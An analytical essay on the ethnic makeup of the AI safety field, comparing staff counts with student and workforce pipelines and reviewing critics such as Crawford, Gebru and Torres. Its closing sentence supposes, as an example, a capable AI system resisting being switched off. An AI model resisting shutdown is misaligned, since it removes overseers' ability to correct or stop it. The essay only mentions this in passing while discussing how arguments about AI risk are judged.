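Indian people account for the entire difference in minority share between IT specialists and all workers. Without them, minorities make up about 12% of both groups. Some of the Indian specialists probably moved to Britain as adults to study or work, so the statistics on UK-domiciled students never included them. The "other groups" row appears to combine Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people with everyone else, which hides the kind of differences seen among students.

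The gap between a group's share of students and its smaller share of workers is clearest for Black people, who made up 13.3% of new UK computer science undergraduates but 3% of IT specialists. Age explains at least part of this gap, since the workforce includes people who graduated in the 1980s, when far fewer Black people studied computing. Unequal success in finding work may also contribute. Among recent graduates in engineering, technology and computing, 11.5% of Black people and 12.9% of Asian people were unemployed 15 months after graduating, compared with 5.8% of white people. These unemployment rates are not adjusted for degree class, university or region.

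Minority and white IT specialists seem to reach junior management at similar rates. In 2023, 40% of minority specialists and 40% of white specialists were managers, supervisors or team leaders, according to BCS's *Ethnicity in tech*. That category is too broad to show who runs companies or research groups.

Minorities made up 35% of IT specialists in London but only 5 or 6% in Wales, Northern Ireland and the North East of England. Google DeepMind and the AI Security Institute are both headquartered in London, so the London figure is a better benchmark for them than the national 21%, but it is less suitable for research groups in Oxford or Cambridge.

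EngineeringUK reports that minorities hold 13.7% of engineering and technology jobs, compared with 17.5% of other jobs. This is consistent with BCS's data because EngineeringUK counts a wide range of engineering jobs as well as computing.

It is unclear how much the AI workforce differs from IT specialists in general. Government surveys of the AI labour market would be a closer match for safety researchers, but they too cover a far wider group.

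### Universities and public bodies

HESA also collects the ethnicity of university staff, including foreign nationals, so staff figures are not directly comparable with student figures. The 15% for UK academic staff in the 2020 count of longtermist organisations covers all subjects. The share in computing may well be higher, since many of its research students come from Asia.

The AI Security Institute is probably the largest public employer of safety researchers in Britain. The government set it up inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and civil service statistics give ethnicity by department. A department-wide figure, like the technology companies' totals, is a poor guide to one technical team because it includes officials who work on broadband, space policy and research funding. It is unclear whether the institute publishes its own breakdown.

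The same is true of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. Even a figure for all its staff would have limited value here, because most of its work is not on AI safety.

### The ethnicity pay gap proposal

A proposed law could make large British employers publish much better data on the ethnicity of their staff. In July 2024 the government promised to make these employers report the difference in pay between ethnic groups, as they have had to do for men and women since 2017. In a consultation from March to June 2025, it also proposed that they publish the ethnic make-up of their workforce and the percentage of staff who had not given their ethnicity. These figures would be more useful than the pay gap for measuring representation. It is unclear when employers would first have to report.

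The duty would not cover small safety organisations, because it would apply only to employers with at least 250 staff. A safety non-profit of that size would employ nearly a quarter of the field's roughly 1,100 researchers. Google DeepMind is large enough, but it would report on its whole British workforce and not on its safety team separately. The AI Security Institute's department would presumably include the institute's staff in its own total.

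Even large employers might not publish figures for every group. Under the proposal, employers would report separately only on groups with at least ten employees. A company with 300 staff, six of them Black, would have to combine those six with another group.

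## How the field compares with its pipeline, and why it might differ

In 2020, people of colour held a much smaller share of jobs at longtermist organisations than of student places at leading American universities. The gap with philosophers or the EA community was smaller and may not have existed. Possible explanations are that people of colour were less interested in the work, less likely to know anyone in the field, less likely to get an offer, or more likely to leave. There is some evidence on each, but not enough to say how much each one matters.

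### The representation ratio

A group's representation ratio is its share of the field divided by its share of the pool used for comparison. A ratio below 1 means that the group is underrepresented. At CHAI, the research centre in Berkeley, 25% of core staff were people of colour in the 2020 count, compared with 40% of students at research-intensive American universities, a ratio of about 0.6. At the British university-based groups, 15% of core staff were people of colour, compared with 22% of students at leading UK universities, a ratio of about 0.7.

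CHAI had only about 16 core staff, so its ratio is very uncertain. Treating them as a random sample of possible staff gives a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 50% for the share of people of colour, and about 0.3 to 1.2 for the ratio. CHAI's figure alone is therefore compatible with equal representation. The evidence for a gap is much stronger for organisations outside universities. People of colour held 5% of core posts at the American organisations, a ratio of about 0.1 on the same comparison, and none at the British ones.

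The ratio also depends heavily on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | People of colour in the group | Ratio for all 459 people in the 2020 count (14%) | Ratio for CHAI (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Survey 2019, counting part-white respondents as white | 13.1% | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| American Philosophical Association | 17% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| EA Survey 2019, counting part-white respondents as people of colour | 19.5% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
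| New US computing doctorates, citizens and permanent residents | 39.6% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Students at research-intensive US universities | 40% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| New US computing doctorates, including visa holders | About 67% | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The doctoral figures are for 2024, four years after the staff count. The last row also depends on a guess that nine in ten visa holders were people of colour.

CHAI appears more racially diverse than philosophy but whiter than computer science. Computer science is probably the better comparison, since CHAI does technical research. Many other organisations in the count employed philosophers, economists and administrators, so no single discipline suits the whole sample. The count's author thought the sample might be about as diverse as top UK philosophy departments, but considered philosophy too narrow a benchmark. The author thought it reasonable to expect at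 least half the staff to be people of colour at the quarter of organisations that focused on AI and were in the San Francisco Bay Area.

A ratio for all people of colour can hide much lower ratios for particular groups. Black people were 0.7% of the 2020 sample and 5.9% of the American citizens and permanent residents who earned computing doctorates in 2024, a ratio of about 0.1. A commenter suggested comparing the organisations with start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, where about 16% of founders were Black or Hispanic. Black and Hispanic people were 1.8% of the 2020 sample, again a ratio of about 0.1.

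People's impressions of diversity in the EA community depend on what they compare it with. In late 2019, Agarwalla, who had hosted a meetup for people of colour at an EA conference in London, ran a survey on ethnic diversity in the movement. One respondent had led a local group in Britain that was more diverse than the surrounding population. Another called the London group "overwhelmingly white", especially compared with the city's universities. Several mentioned how many Asian people were involved. Agarwalla observed that the Asian share might be similar to the US population's but low compared with the fields EA usually recruits from.

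### The dispute over the right target

In the comments on the forum post *On applause lights and costly counters*, two people argued about which pool the field should try to match. Will, who wrote the post, had described an internship programme with a fixed number of places, whose best applicants were mostly white men. Will thought that taking more women and people of colour would mean lowering the bar for them. Peter, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, replied that the programme's organisers should ask why its best applicants were white men, and that lowering the bar by race or sex is usually illegal in the United States.

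Will answered with a toy example about technical AI safety in which 65% of undergraduates in relevant subjects are white and 80% are male. Most of the best safety researchers should then also be white men, in about those proportions. Will argued that raising the share of people of colour much above 35% would take more and more resources, and that a target of 50% would be a mistake. Will accepted that the shortage among undergraduates was a problem, but didn't think people building the safety field should be the ones to solve it.

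Peter agreed that ambitious targets have diminishing returns, that the world's population is the wrong benchmark, and that AI safety inherits a shortage from the fields that supply it. Rethink Priorities had no agreed target, but was considering matching the makeup of science and technology PhDs, or of the staff at RAND or Brookings, two large American policy institutes. However, Peter argued that AI safety was also less diverse than the fields it recruits from, partly because of systematic problems worth fixing. Peter also thought the safety field was responsible for some of the work of widening the pool.

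The 65% was only illustrative, and recent figures for undergraduates are much lower. White students earned 36% of computer science bachelor's degrees among American residents of known race in 2025, and made up about half of UK students starting the subject in 2023–24. Applying Will's reasoning to these numbers gives an expected share of 50% to 64% people of colour. The 65% is closer to the white share of new computing doctorates among American citizens and permanent residents, which was 55% in 2024, but the doctorate figure excludes everyone on a visa.

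The 2020 count supports Peter's claim that organisations were less diverse than their pipelines, at least for the charities. Even against Will's hypothetical pool of 35% people of colour, the sample's ratio would be only 0.4. The count doesn't show that the organisations could fix the cause.

Neither side said which people of colour the target should cover. Most people of colour in American computing are Asian, so an organisation could match the pool's share of people of colour without employing anyone Black or Hispanic.

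Will and Peter agreed more on what to do in practice. Will said the selectors had already ranked every application when the question of diversity came up, and Peter, who had been in the same position, agreed that little can be done at that point. The programme planned to reach out to underrepresented groups before its next round.

### How several small differences can produce a large gap

Suppose that a group makes up a share *p* of the pool and *f* of the staff. The chance that one of its members is on the staff, relative to everyone else's chance, is:

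(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ÷ (*p* / (1 − *p*))

For CHAI, *f* is 0.25 and *p* is 0.40, so the result is 0.33 ÷ 0.67, or 0.5. If American research universities were the right pool, people of colour there were about half as likely as white people to be on CHAI's staff. (This is lower than the representation ratio of 0.6 because it compares people of colour with white people, not with the whole pool.)

This relative chance is roughly the product of three ratios comparing people of colour with white people: how likely they are to apply, how likely applicants are to be hired, and how long those hired stay. If each ratio were 0.8, the product would be 0.51, so an organisation could have about half the expected number of people of colour without an alarming gap at any single stage. One large gap could have the same effect, for example if people of colour were half as likely to apply but equally likely to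 be hired and to stay.

### Different interests

In a comment on the 2020 count, a person of Asian descent who had joined online longtermist discussions since the 1990s thought that racial groups took part at different rates because they tended to have different philosophies and interests, and worried that hiring goals would ignore this. They wrote that the discussions had always skewed white, and that they knew of no other frequent participant of Asian descent even ten years earlier. They said they had never faced discrimination in these circles or felt that people took their ideas less seriously because of race. They also said that several AI-focused organisations had tried to recruit them for research and leadership roles, which they turned down for personal reasons.

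Surveys of the EA community offer little evidence of a large racial difference in interests. About 3,000 people rated causes in the 2022 EA Survey. Elsey and Moss's *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* reports that white respondents had a slightly stronger preference for longtermist causes, including AI risk, over causes such as global poverty, after adjusting for age, gender, engagement with EA and several other factors. The 2024 survey asked respondents how they would divide the movement's resources among broad groups of causes. Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* reports no substantial link between white identity and the share given to longtermist causes. The two surveys used different measures, so the small difference may still exist.

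These surveys cover only people who had already joined the movement. If people of colour were less often drawn to its philosophy, those who did join might still have similar priorities to white members. A survey of computing students would be a better test, especially if it included questions about whether they had heard of AI safety and would consider working on it.

Half the American AI experts in Pew's survey were Asian, so a general lack of interest in AI can't explain the gap. The difference would have to be in attitudes to safety, or to the movement that supplied many of the field's early staff. It is also unlikely that few Black people are interested in the field, since hundreds contacted BASE within about two months of its launch.

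### Recruitment through personal networks

If organisations hire people they know, and people mostly know others of their own race, a field that starts out white will tend to stay that way. People of colour who got in would then probably have relied less on personal contacts than white people did.

The evidence for this is mixed. In 2022, respondents who were not white were generally more likely to say that social contact with people in EA, such as through local groups and conferences, had been important for getting involved, according to *EA Survey 2022*. This suggests that the movement's social networks do reach people of colour. In 2024, by contrast, respondents who were not white more often named sources that anyone can find online:

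| Important for getting involved in EA, 2024 | Non-white respondents | White respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 65.0% | 58.4% |
| EA Forum | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| Online EA community | 13.5% | 7.4% |
| EA Virtual Programs | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The 2024 pattern fits the networks explanation better, but it could also arise because people of colour joined more recently, when more of the movement was online, or because more of them live far from a local group. Both surveys also miss people who never joined because they had no contacts in the movement.

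Contacts may matter more for getting a job in AI safety than for getting involved in EA. In a small field, assessors often know some of the applicants. For this reason, one EA staff member who has worked on diversity favours hiding names in the early stages of hiring, and finds it easier to grade a test neutrally without knowing who took it.

Job advertisements can also affect who applies. The 2020 count describes a longtermist organisation's advertisement that lacked the usual line welcoming applicants from all backgrounds. It argues that the line takes no effort to include, so leaving it out suggests that the employer doesn't care, especially if its team page is all white. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it in the safety field.

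### Selection

Application records would be the best evidence on selection, but the MATS data are too sparse to show whether selectors favour any racial group. American computing departments make offers to Black and white doctoral applicants at about the same rate. This is weak evidence about small charities, which use different criteria and often hire one person at a time.

Several EA organisations have tried hiding applicants' identities in the first stages of hiring. They reported that this did not seem to bring more people from underrepresented groups into the later stages. If selectors had been rejecting people because of their names, hiding the names should have helped. However, the organisations published no figures, and anonymous review can't remove bias from interviews or from the selection criteria. Research in other sectors is mixed, and some employers favour women and minorities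 when they can see who the applicants are.

Another organisation kept its hiring rounds open until it had qualified candidates from underrepresented groups. It ended this practice because the rounds lasted so long that its programmes struggled for lack of staff. This suggests that few such candidates applied, although one employer's experience may not be typical.

An African applicant moving into AI policy and governance gave a very different account from the long-time Asian participant's. In a comment on a history of EA's diversity efforts, the applicant reported repeated rejections from fellowships and mentoring programmes, and wondered whether location had played a role. They didn't want lower standards, but thought the current system might select for "geographic and institutional privilege alongside competence". They wanted more remote opportunities, entry-level roles that don't require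 extensive credentials, and mentors for people from poorer countries.

Repeated rejection is also common among applicants who face no bias, because the programmes are competitive. MATS made offers to about 5% of applicants in its summer 2026 round. If decisions were independent, someone with a 5% chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of being rejected by all ten. One person's results aren't enough to tell whether the African applicant was unlucky, was less experienced than others, or faced barriers because of race, nationality or the lack of local opportunities.

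The two accounts are compatible because one comes from someone with decades of contacts whom organisations sought out, and the other comes from a newcomer on another continent.

Visa rules may also keep people out of the field. An employer that can't sponsor visas excludes most new computing doctoral graduates in the US, many of whom are probably Asian. But this can't explain why the ratio is low when the comparison group is limited to citizens and permanent residents, who don't need sponsorship.

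### Unwelcoming experiences

Agarwalla collected answers in November and December 2019 through the EA Forum and three Facebook groups. Of the 94 people who agreed to share their answers, 27 (29%) identified with a non-white race or ethnicity. Another four were of mixed race or had a more complicated relationship to the question.

Fifty-seven people described experiences related to ethnic diversity. Sixteen of them were in the non-white or complicated groups, and three of those 16 reported negative experiences of their own. The write-up gives this as 37.5%, but three out of 16 is 19%. All three worked or had worked at EA organisations.

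One of the three, a woman of colour, felt that people questioned her intellectual ability. She wrote that her manager treated her criticisms of the organisation's effectiveness as oversensitivity instead of engaging with the argument. The second had heard one person say that brown women were less competent and someone else compare workplace diversity to "giving bonus points". The third, a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, described feeling out of place as an organiser facing "a sea of white faces".

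Most of the others described much better treatment. One had never felt out of place because of race, and another wrote that virtually everyone they had met in EA was warm or at least neutral. A third said people in Singapore and London had always listened to them respectfully, but they hesitated to disagree on smaller matters when they were visibly the only minority in the group, for fear of seeming not to understand. Colleagues could easily miss this, because the person just says less.

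White respondents reported problems too. One objected to discussions of race and IQ, and another had seen white people in EA confuse two people of the same ethnic minority. Someone in the Bay Area said they would feel awkward bringing friends of colour to events that were so white. If others feel the same, an unwelcoming atmosphere could also mean that fewer people of colour are recruited through people they know.

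The survey is good evidence that some staff had bad experiences, but not of how common these were. People with strong views on diversity were probably more likely to take part, as Agarwalla acknowledged, while people who were put off the movement early on were unlikely to see the survey. It didn't include a question about where people worked, so it is unclear how many staff of colour had no complaints. An EA Survey analyst pointed out in the comments that their larger survey had about ten times as many non-white respondents, though it did not include these questions.

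### The 2025 pilot study of AI workplaces

Abdulsalam, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace*, surveyed people who research or apply AI of any kind, not safety researchers in particular. The project came from groups that support underrepresented people in AI, including Women in Machine Learning and Black in AI. The survey ran online from November 2023 to March 2024. Of the 1,260 people who took part, 796 gave complete responses, 335 of them with employers in the US and 71 in the UK. About 56% worked or studied in academia and the rest worked in industry.

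Respondents rated statements about their workplace, such as whether colleagues valued their perspective, on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". All the statements were positive, so the researchers counted any disagreement as unfavourable. They classed white, East Asian and South Asian respondents as the racial majority and everyone else as the minority.

East and South Asian respondents gave fewer unfavourable answers than Black and Hispanic respondents did. White respondents gave about as many unfavourable answers as some minority groups. The researchers attribute this to the large number of white women in the sample, since women reported worse experiences than men. When they separated the answers by gender, respondents in the racial minority reported worse experiences than those in the majority, especially among women and non-binary people.

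The results on microaggressions, which are subtle slights or acts of bias, were less clear. Of the respondents, 384 said they had experienced them because they belonged to an underrepresented group. Respondents in the racial minority made up 28.9% of these people and about 30% of the whole sample, so they were no more likely than the majority to report microaggressions. Among the 176 people who gave details, those in the racial minority more often reported that others treated them as foreigners or assumed they were criminals.

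The survey also asked how often people had thought about leaving their employer for reasons related to diversity and inclusion. Of the 796 respondents, 152 (19%) had thought about it at least several times a year, and their racial make-up was close to that of the whole sample.

Abdulsalam and colleagues recruited heavily through the support groups' mailing lists and events, and about 61% of respondents were women, compared with around 22% of the AI workforce. They warn that the sample doesn't represent the field. The results are modest evidence that Black and Hispanic people have worse experiences in AI workplaces than Asian people do. The results do little to explain why safety charities employed so few Asian people, because Abdulsalam and colleagues counted most Asian respondents as part of the majority.

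Safety teams may also differ from the rest of the AI workforce. Google DeepMind had 67 respondents, more than any other company, and its results did not differ significantly from those of other employers. The researchers had too few responses to report on race at any single employer, and they did not separate safety staff from other staff.

### Departures

The slightly higher share of people of colour among former staff in the 2020 count is a weak hint that they may leave sooner. The 2024 EA Survey suggests that those still in the movement are about as content as white members:

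| EA Survey, 2024 | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the community (1–10) | 7.13 | 7.22 |
| Likelihood of still being involved in three years (1–7) | 5.53 | 5.54 |
| Involvement had improved their mental health | 35.9% | 40.8% |
| Involvement had harmed their mental health | 15.6% | 10.6% |

The differences in satisfaction and expected involvement are far too small to matter. But people who were unhappy enough to leave are mostly missing from the survey. The averages also combine all non-white respondents, so they could hide a problem that affects only the field's few Black members.

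Interviews with former staff could fill this gap, but few people of colour have been on staff. Between 2017 and 2022, an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism interviewed women who had worked for four especially homogeneous organisations, or had turned down jobs there. Only about three people of colour worked at the four organisations combined. The people of colour the employee spoke to said little about race beyond what would make the workplace better for everyone.

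### Explanations that the evidence can't separate

Lack of interest and lack of contacts are especially hard to tell apart, because application records leave out people who never applied. A computing graduate might not apply for an AI safety job because they have never heard of the field, or because they know about it and prefer other work. Someone who attends one meeting, finds it uncomfortably white and never returns may also look uninterested.

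Staff pages also don't show whether a group's share of staff is low because few were hired or because they left sooner. If people of colour were 20% of hires but stayed half as long as white colleagues, they would make up about 11% of staff at any one time. Their share would be the same at an organisation where they were 11% of hires and stayed just as long as white colleagues. The first organisation would need to find out why people left, while the second would need to look at its recruitment.

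Organisations outside universities are much whiter than university-based groups, a difference that fits almost every explanation. According to the 2020 count, universities' formal diversity policies might play an important role. Universities also advertise more widely, have more experience of sponsoring visas, and hire for different kinds of work. The count included too few university-based groups to test these possibilities against each other.

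## Criticism of the field's whiteness, and the replies

The two best-known critics of the field's whiteness, Kate Crawford and Timnit Gebru, described slightly different groups. Crawford wrote in 2016 about the most prominent people warning of superintelligence, and Gebru wrote in 2022 about the EA movement. The limited evidence supports their criticism more strongly for the leaders of these groups than for ordinary members. More recent critics, some of them inside the field, make narrower claims that are easier to check.

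The critics also object to different things. Some think the field excludes people unfairly. Others think it misses talented researchers, lacks public legitimacy, or chooses its problems badly because of who works in it. A field could treat every applicant fairly and still have little legitimacy in Nigeria or India, so each objection needs its own answer.

### Crawford and Gebru on who has influence

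Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made her case in a 2016 New York Times opinion essay, *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. Warnings from people such as Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences, but she argued that machine learning might already be worsening inequality at work, at home and in the courts. In a passage that Boing Boing reproduced, she described the loudest voices on superintelligence as "affluent white men". She suggested that their greatest fear might be a machine that outranked them, but said that people who already faced bias were in danger now.

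Nobody seems to have counted those voices in 2016. The nearest figure is from the 2020 count of staff pages, in which white people held 96% of leadership positions at longtermist organisations. Crawford was probably right about race, though the count didn't cover wealth. Her title fits AI as a whole less well, at least today. Only 32% of the American experts in Pew's 2024 survey were white, and white men must have been an even smaller share.

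Crawford's conclusion that worry about advanced AI is a distraction holds only if the money and attention would otherwise have gone to problems such as biased hiring software. It doesn't follow from who is worried. Most non-profits in the field rely on donors who worry about advanced AI, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article on the AI news site Transformer. Many of those donors might never have paid for work on bias. The worry may still draw public attention away from bias, since newspapers and legislators have limited time for AI.

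Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the biases of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned, according to TIME. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (Gebru, 2022), published in Wired, described EA as an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley. She argued that this group had gained alarming influence over AI research, and that this had led to a race to release harmful systems in the name of safety.

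The EA Survey from the same year partly supports her claim. White people made up 78% of respondents, less than their share of the population of England and Wales. If two-thirds of members were men, as in AE Studio's later survey of the movement, and men were as likely as women to be white, then about 52% of members were white men, which is too few for "overwhelmingly". Most members probably didn't live near Oxford or San Francisco either, since fewer than half of the 2024 respondents lived in the US or the UK.

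However, Gebru was writing about power, and the 2020 leadership figure supports both her and Crawford on race. The figure is two years older than her article and covers only longtermist organisations, but those are the part of EA that works on AI.

*The Whiteness of AI* (2020), by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of Cambridge, examines how people depict AI in humanoid robots, virtual assistants, stock images and films. It argues that most of these depictions are white in colour, apparent ethnicity or both. Its subject differs from that of the two previous criticisms, and its findings aren't evidence about who does AI research.

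### The argument from eugenics

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper in First Monday that traced the movement's ideas to eugenics. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want technology to give people much longer lives and new abilities. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that the acronym avoided the need to list every ideology each time someone like Bostrom came up. Bostrom helped to found longtermism and had close ties to rationalists and to EA, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years.

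DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the argument that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, rests on values from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. According to this argument, the old eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and ableism, remain widespread among those trying to build AGI. The systems they build therefore harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, outlines the historical part of the argument, which distinguishes an early wave of eugenics, concerned with who should have children, from a later one that relied on genetic technology.

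The paper's main claims are about ideas and attitudes, so figures on the field's composition can't confirm or refute them. A survey could test whether racist attitudes are common, but none of the community surveys seems to have measured this, and the available evidence is anecdotal. Transformer notes that LessWrong, where many alignment researchers publish, also hosts posts on "techno-eugenics". In late 2025 a commenter on the EA Forum complained of an alarming degree of sympathy for, or curiosity about, racist and far-right views among Bay Area rationalists. The commenter thought EA would find it hard to become more diverse while the two communities remained so close. Neither source indicates how many people hold such views, especially among safety researchers at companies and universities.

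In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan describes the beliefs as only loosely connected and asks whether the label is informative. The people it covers disagree about AGI. Torres argues, in an article that DAIR links to, that effective altruists and effective accelerationists imagine more or less the same future. Even if they do, many effective altruists want to slow down or stop the AI development that effective accelerationists want to speed up.

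Gebru and Torres could answer that worries about safety helped start the AI race. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). That would be a good reason to distrust the movement's judgement, but it doesn't show that the motive was eugenic.

### Bostrom's email

Critics found stronger material in an email Bostrom sent to a mailing list for Extropians in 1996, when he was a student in London. He wrote that Black people were "more stupid" than white people, said he thought this was true, and used a racial slur. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* connected the email to his academic work, in which he had listed "dysgenic pressures" among the threats to humanity, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children than intelligent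 people.

Bostrom published the email himself on 9 January 2023, after hearing that someone was searching the list's archives. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, denied that it had ever represented his views, and noted that he had apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He called it deeply unfair that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to disparities, sometimes including ones in cognitive ability. He took no position on whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, because it was not his area of expertise.

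He rejected eugenics "as the term is commonly understood", but favoured letting parents make most decisions about genetic screening and some kinds of enhancement. His dispute with Gebru and Torres is therefore partly about what counts as eugenics, because the later wave they describe includes technologies he would defend as a matter of parental choice.

Oxford opened an investigation and condemned the views in the email "in the strongest terms possible", according to EdCentral. By August 2023 the university had concluded that Bostrom was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The published wording of this conclusion is an extract, with gaps, that Bostrom added to the apology.

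The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his "recklessly flawed and reprehensible words" in a one-paragraph statement on the EA Forum and said that a core belief of EA is that all people count equally. The top-voted comment disputed this, partly because common methods in health economics give more weight to saving the young. Others replied that the centre obviously meant impartiality, meaning that a person's wellbeing matters just as much wherever they live. One commenter accused the centre of publicly turning on a long-term colleague. Another answered that leaders should expect more scrutiny, and that silence would put a leader's comfort above everyone else's safety.

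The statement's drafter later apologised for how it had appeared. It was originally a quotation for journalists, and posting it on the forum was a mistake. However, the drafter was glad members had heard that the centre cared about inclusion.

Another forum post, *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, describes debating race and IQ as "exceptionally emotionally tough". Its writer rarely posted on the forum and planned to stay out of any long argument in the comments. If others felt the same, the comments overrepresent people whom the subject didn't upset.

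An email from 1996 is not evidence about the field's composition in 2023 or now. It might have put people of colour off joining, but the EA Survey shows no sign of a large effect. The share of respondents who were not solely white rose from 22% in 2022 to 25% in 2024, though the survey can't show how many more people of colour would have joined without the scandal.

### Unfair exclusion

Wagner, BASE's founder, makes the most specific case that the field is unfair. In an open letter to a sceptical friend, Wagner asks why a community working on a problem that affects everyone is "so overwhelmingly missing Black researchers". The claim was accurate for longtermist organisations in 2020, the year of the latest count, when three of the 459 people on their staff pages appeared to be Black.

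Wagner expects the friend to blame the pipeline, and answers with three barriers that do not require anyone to be prejudiced. Grant-makers rely on personal introductions and on trust built up in a few universities and forums. Fellowship programs ask applicants for a track record in a field that has barely recruited from historically Black colleges and universities, then treat the lack of one as a lack of interest. Employers look for "culture fit", which in practice means knowing certain forum threads and thought experiments rather than the mathematics.

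The first barrier has some independent support. Alex Altair, who had recently vetted applicants for a new research team, told Transformer that it was "so much easier" to take someone already known to the team than a stranger from the internet. Funding is also concentrated, so applicants unknown to the staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) have few other places to seek funding. Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI.

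One reply is that these barriers aren't racial, since a white graduate of a little-known university in Ohio has no introductions either. Wagner would presumably answer that the barriers still fall more heavily on Black applicants, because people already in the field are mostly white and tend to know people like themselves. Both arguments could support open calls and tests of skill, which would also help the Ohio graduate.

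There would be more disagreement about measures that take race into account. A donor who commented on the 2020 count warned that racial hiring goals would put competence second and lead to token minority hires. The donor recalled being told at another workplace not to hire the best candidate, a white man, because of a diversity quota. The count's author replied that they were also worried about quotas. The author's suggestions included advertising to communities with many people of colour, mentoring, and considering interns and volunteers of colour for permanent jobs.

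In another EA Forum discussion, one person argued that every extra condition on hiring, including diversity, means giving up some quality. Another replied that many diversity efforts try to remove a condition that nobody had noticed. If that condition is knowing someone on the team, removing it needn't lower the quality of hires, though vetting strangers takes time. Choosing a weaker candidate because of race would lower quality.

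A few people in EA oppose special outreach for a different reason. One argued that joining the movement requires a large personal sacrifice, and that it would be wrong to ask this disproportionately of marginalised people. Others replied that many of the jobs pay well, and that marginalised people can decide for themselves whether to make the sacrifice.

### Lost talent

BASE argued in its first funding appeal that its recruits were valuable to industry and would probably work on making AI more capable if nobody brought them into safety. Tzu Kit Chan, an adviser to BASE, wrote on its later appeal that without more Black people the field would miss talented contributors to "the most important conversation of the century".

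The donor who objected to hiring goals also replied to this, arguing that there is no special reason to concentrate on race because each organisation is so small that it misses a vast number of good candidates of every kind.

An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose that 10,000 people could do safety research, 4,000 of them people of colour, and that ability doesn't differ between groups. The field has 100 jobs and hires the best applicants. Every white candidate applies, but only half of the people of colour do. About 20 of the best 100 candidates then don't apply, and people ranked between 101st and 125th take their places.

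The field loses little if the 110th-best researcher is nearly as good as the tenth, but the loss could be serious if a few exceptional people produce most of the important results, because on average each of them has a one-in-five chance of being absent. If Black candidates alone applied at half the normal rate, and they made up 5% of the 10,000, only two or three of the best 100 would be missing.

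The donor's reply is strong if the field loses more good candidates for other reasons. If half of all candidates had never heard of AI safety, the field would be missing 50 of the best 100, and general advertising would help more than outreach to any one group. The field is also not short of entry-level applicants. Applications to MATS grew roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer.

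But the cost of reaching a group matters as well as its size. BASE has run its programmes on very little money, and many of its recruits come from outside the existing network, where advertising on the usual forums might never reach them. It is too early to know how many of them will go on to do good research, and therefore how much talent this adds.

### Public legitimacy

Some critics think a mostly white field will struggle to persuade the rest of the world, however good its research. The 2020 count raised the question of how a policymaker in the Global South would regard "global priorities research" from organisations as white as South Dakota, and how a Chinese strategist would regard their papers on sharing the benefits of AI for the common good. BASE similarly argues that serious progress on a global pause treaty would need researchers from Africa and Latin America.

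The criticism has grown sharper as the field has turned to public campaigning. In March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer described the crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. This is a reporter's impression of one protest, and many of the protesters may not have been researchers.

The same article quotes Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded The Frame, which trains people to make videos and other content about AI safety. Singh argues that a solution in which "brown people don't have a voice" won't benefit people like Singh, and asks the field, "how do you know how I feel?" Singh also complains that people in AI safety rarely do anything without firm proof that it will work. Nobody has yet made the movement much more diverse, so there is no proof that doing so would help pass laws.

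Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, opposes building a popular movement at all. He thinks the field's main assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could damage both. He also fears that a movement with many causes would drop existential risk. This fear has some support from a 2025 poll by Seismic, in which every demographic group put existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape the result.

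Hiring more people of colour in Berkeley would do little for legitimacy abroad, since a Black researcher from Chicago doesn't represent Nigeria and an Asian American doesn't represent China. Members of EA had a similar argument over whether to invite more people from poor countries to conferences, especially for discussions of global poverty. One member thought the people whom charities try to help should take part. Another replied that a few hand-picked villagers would tend to come from local elites, and that surveys represent a community better. Surveys could also show what people in many countries want from AI, but without colleagues from those countries, researchers might face no objection if they ignored the results.

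### Priorities shaped by who is present

The last objection is that a mostly white field studies the wrong problems or misses some important ones. Crawford and Gebru both make versions of it. In 2025 the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, argued that discussion of AI safety mainly serves technology institutions in rich countries, and often favours abstract future scenarios over present harms to marginalised people. BASE, which shares the field's concern about extreme risks, argues that the absence of Black researchers narrows the questions people ask and the risks they recognise.

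One reply is that whether an argument about AI risk is sound doesn't depend on the race of the person making it. For example, whether a capable AI system would resist being switched off depends on how the system works.

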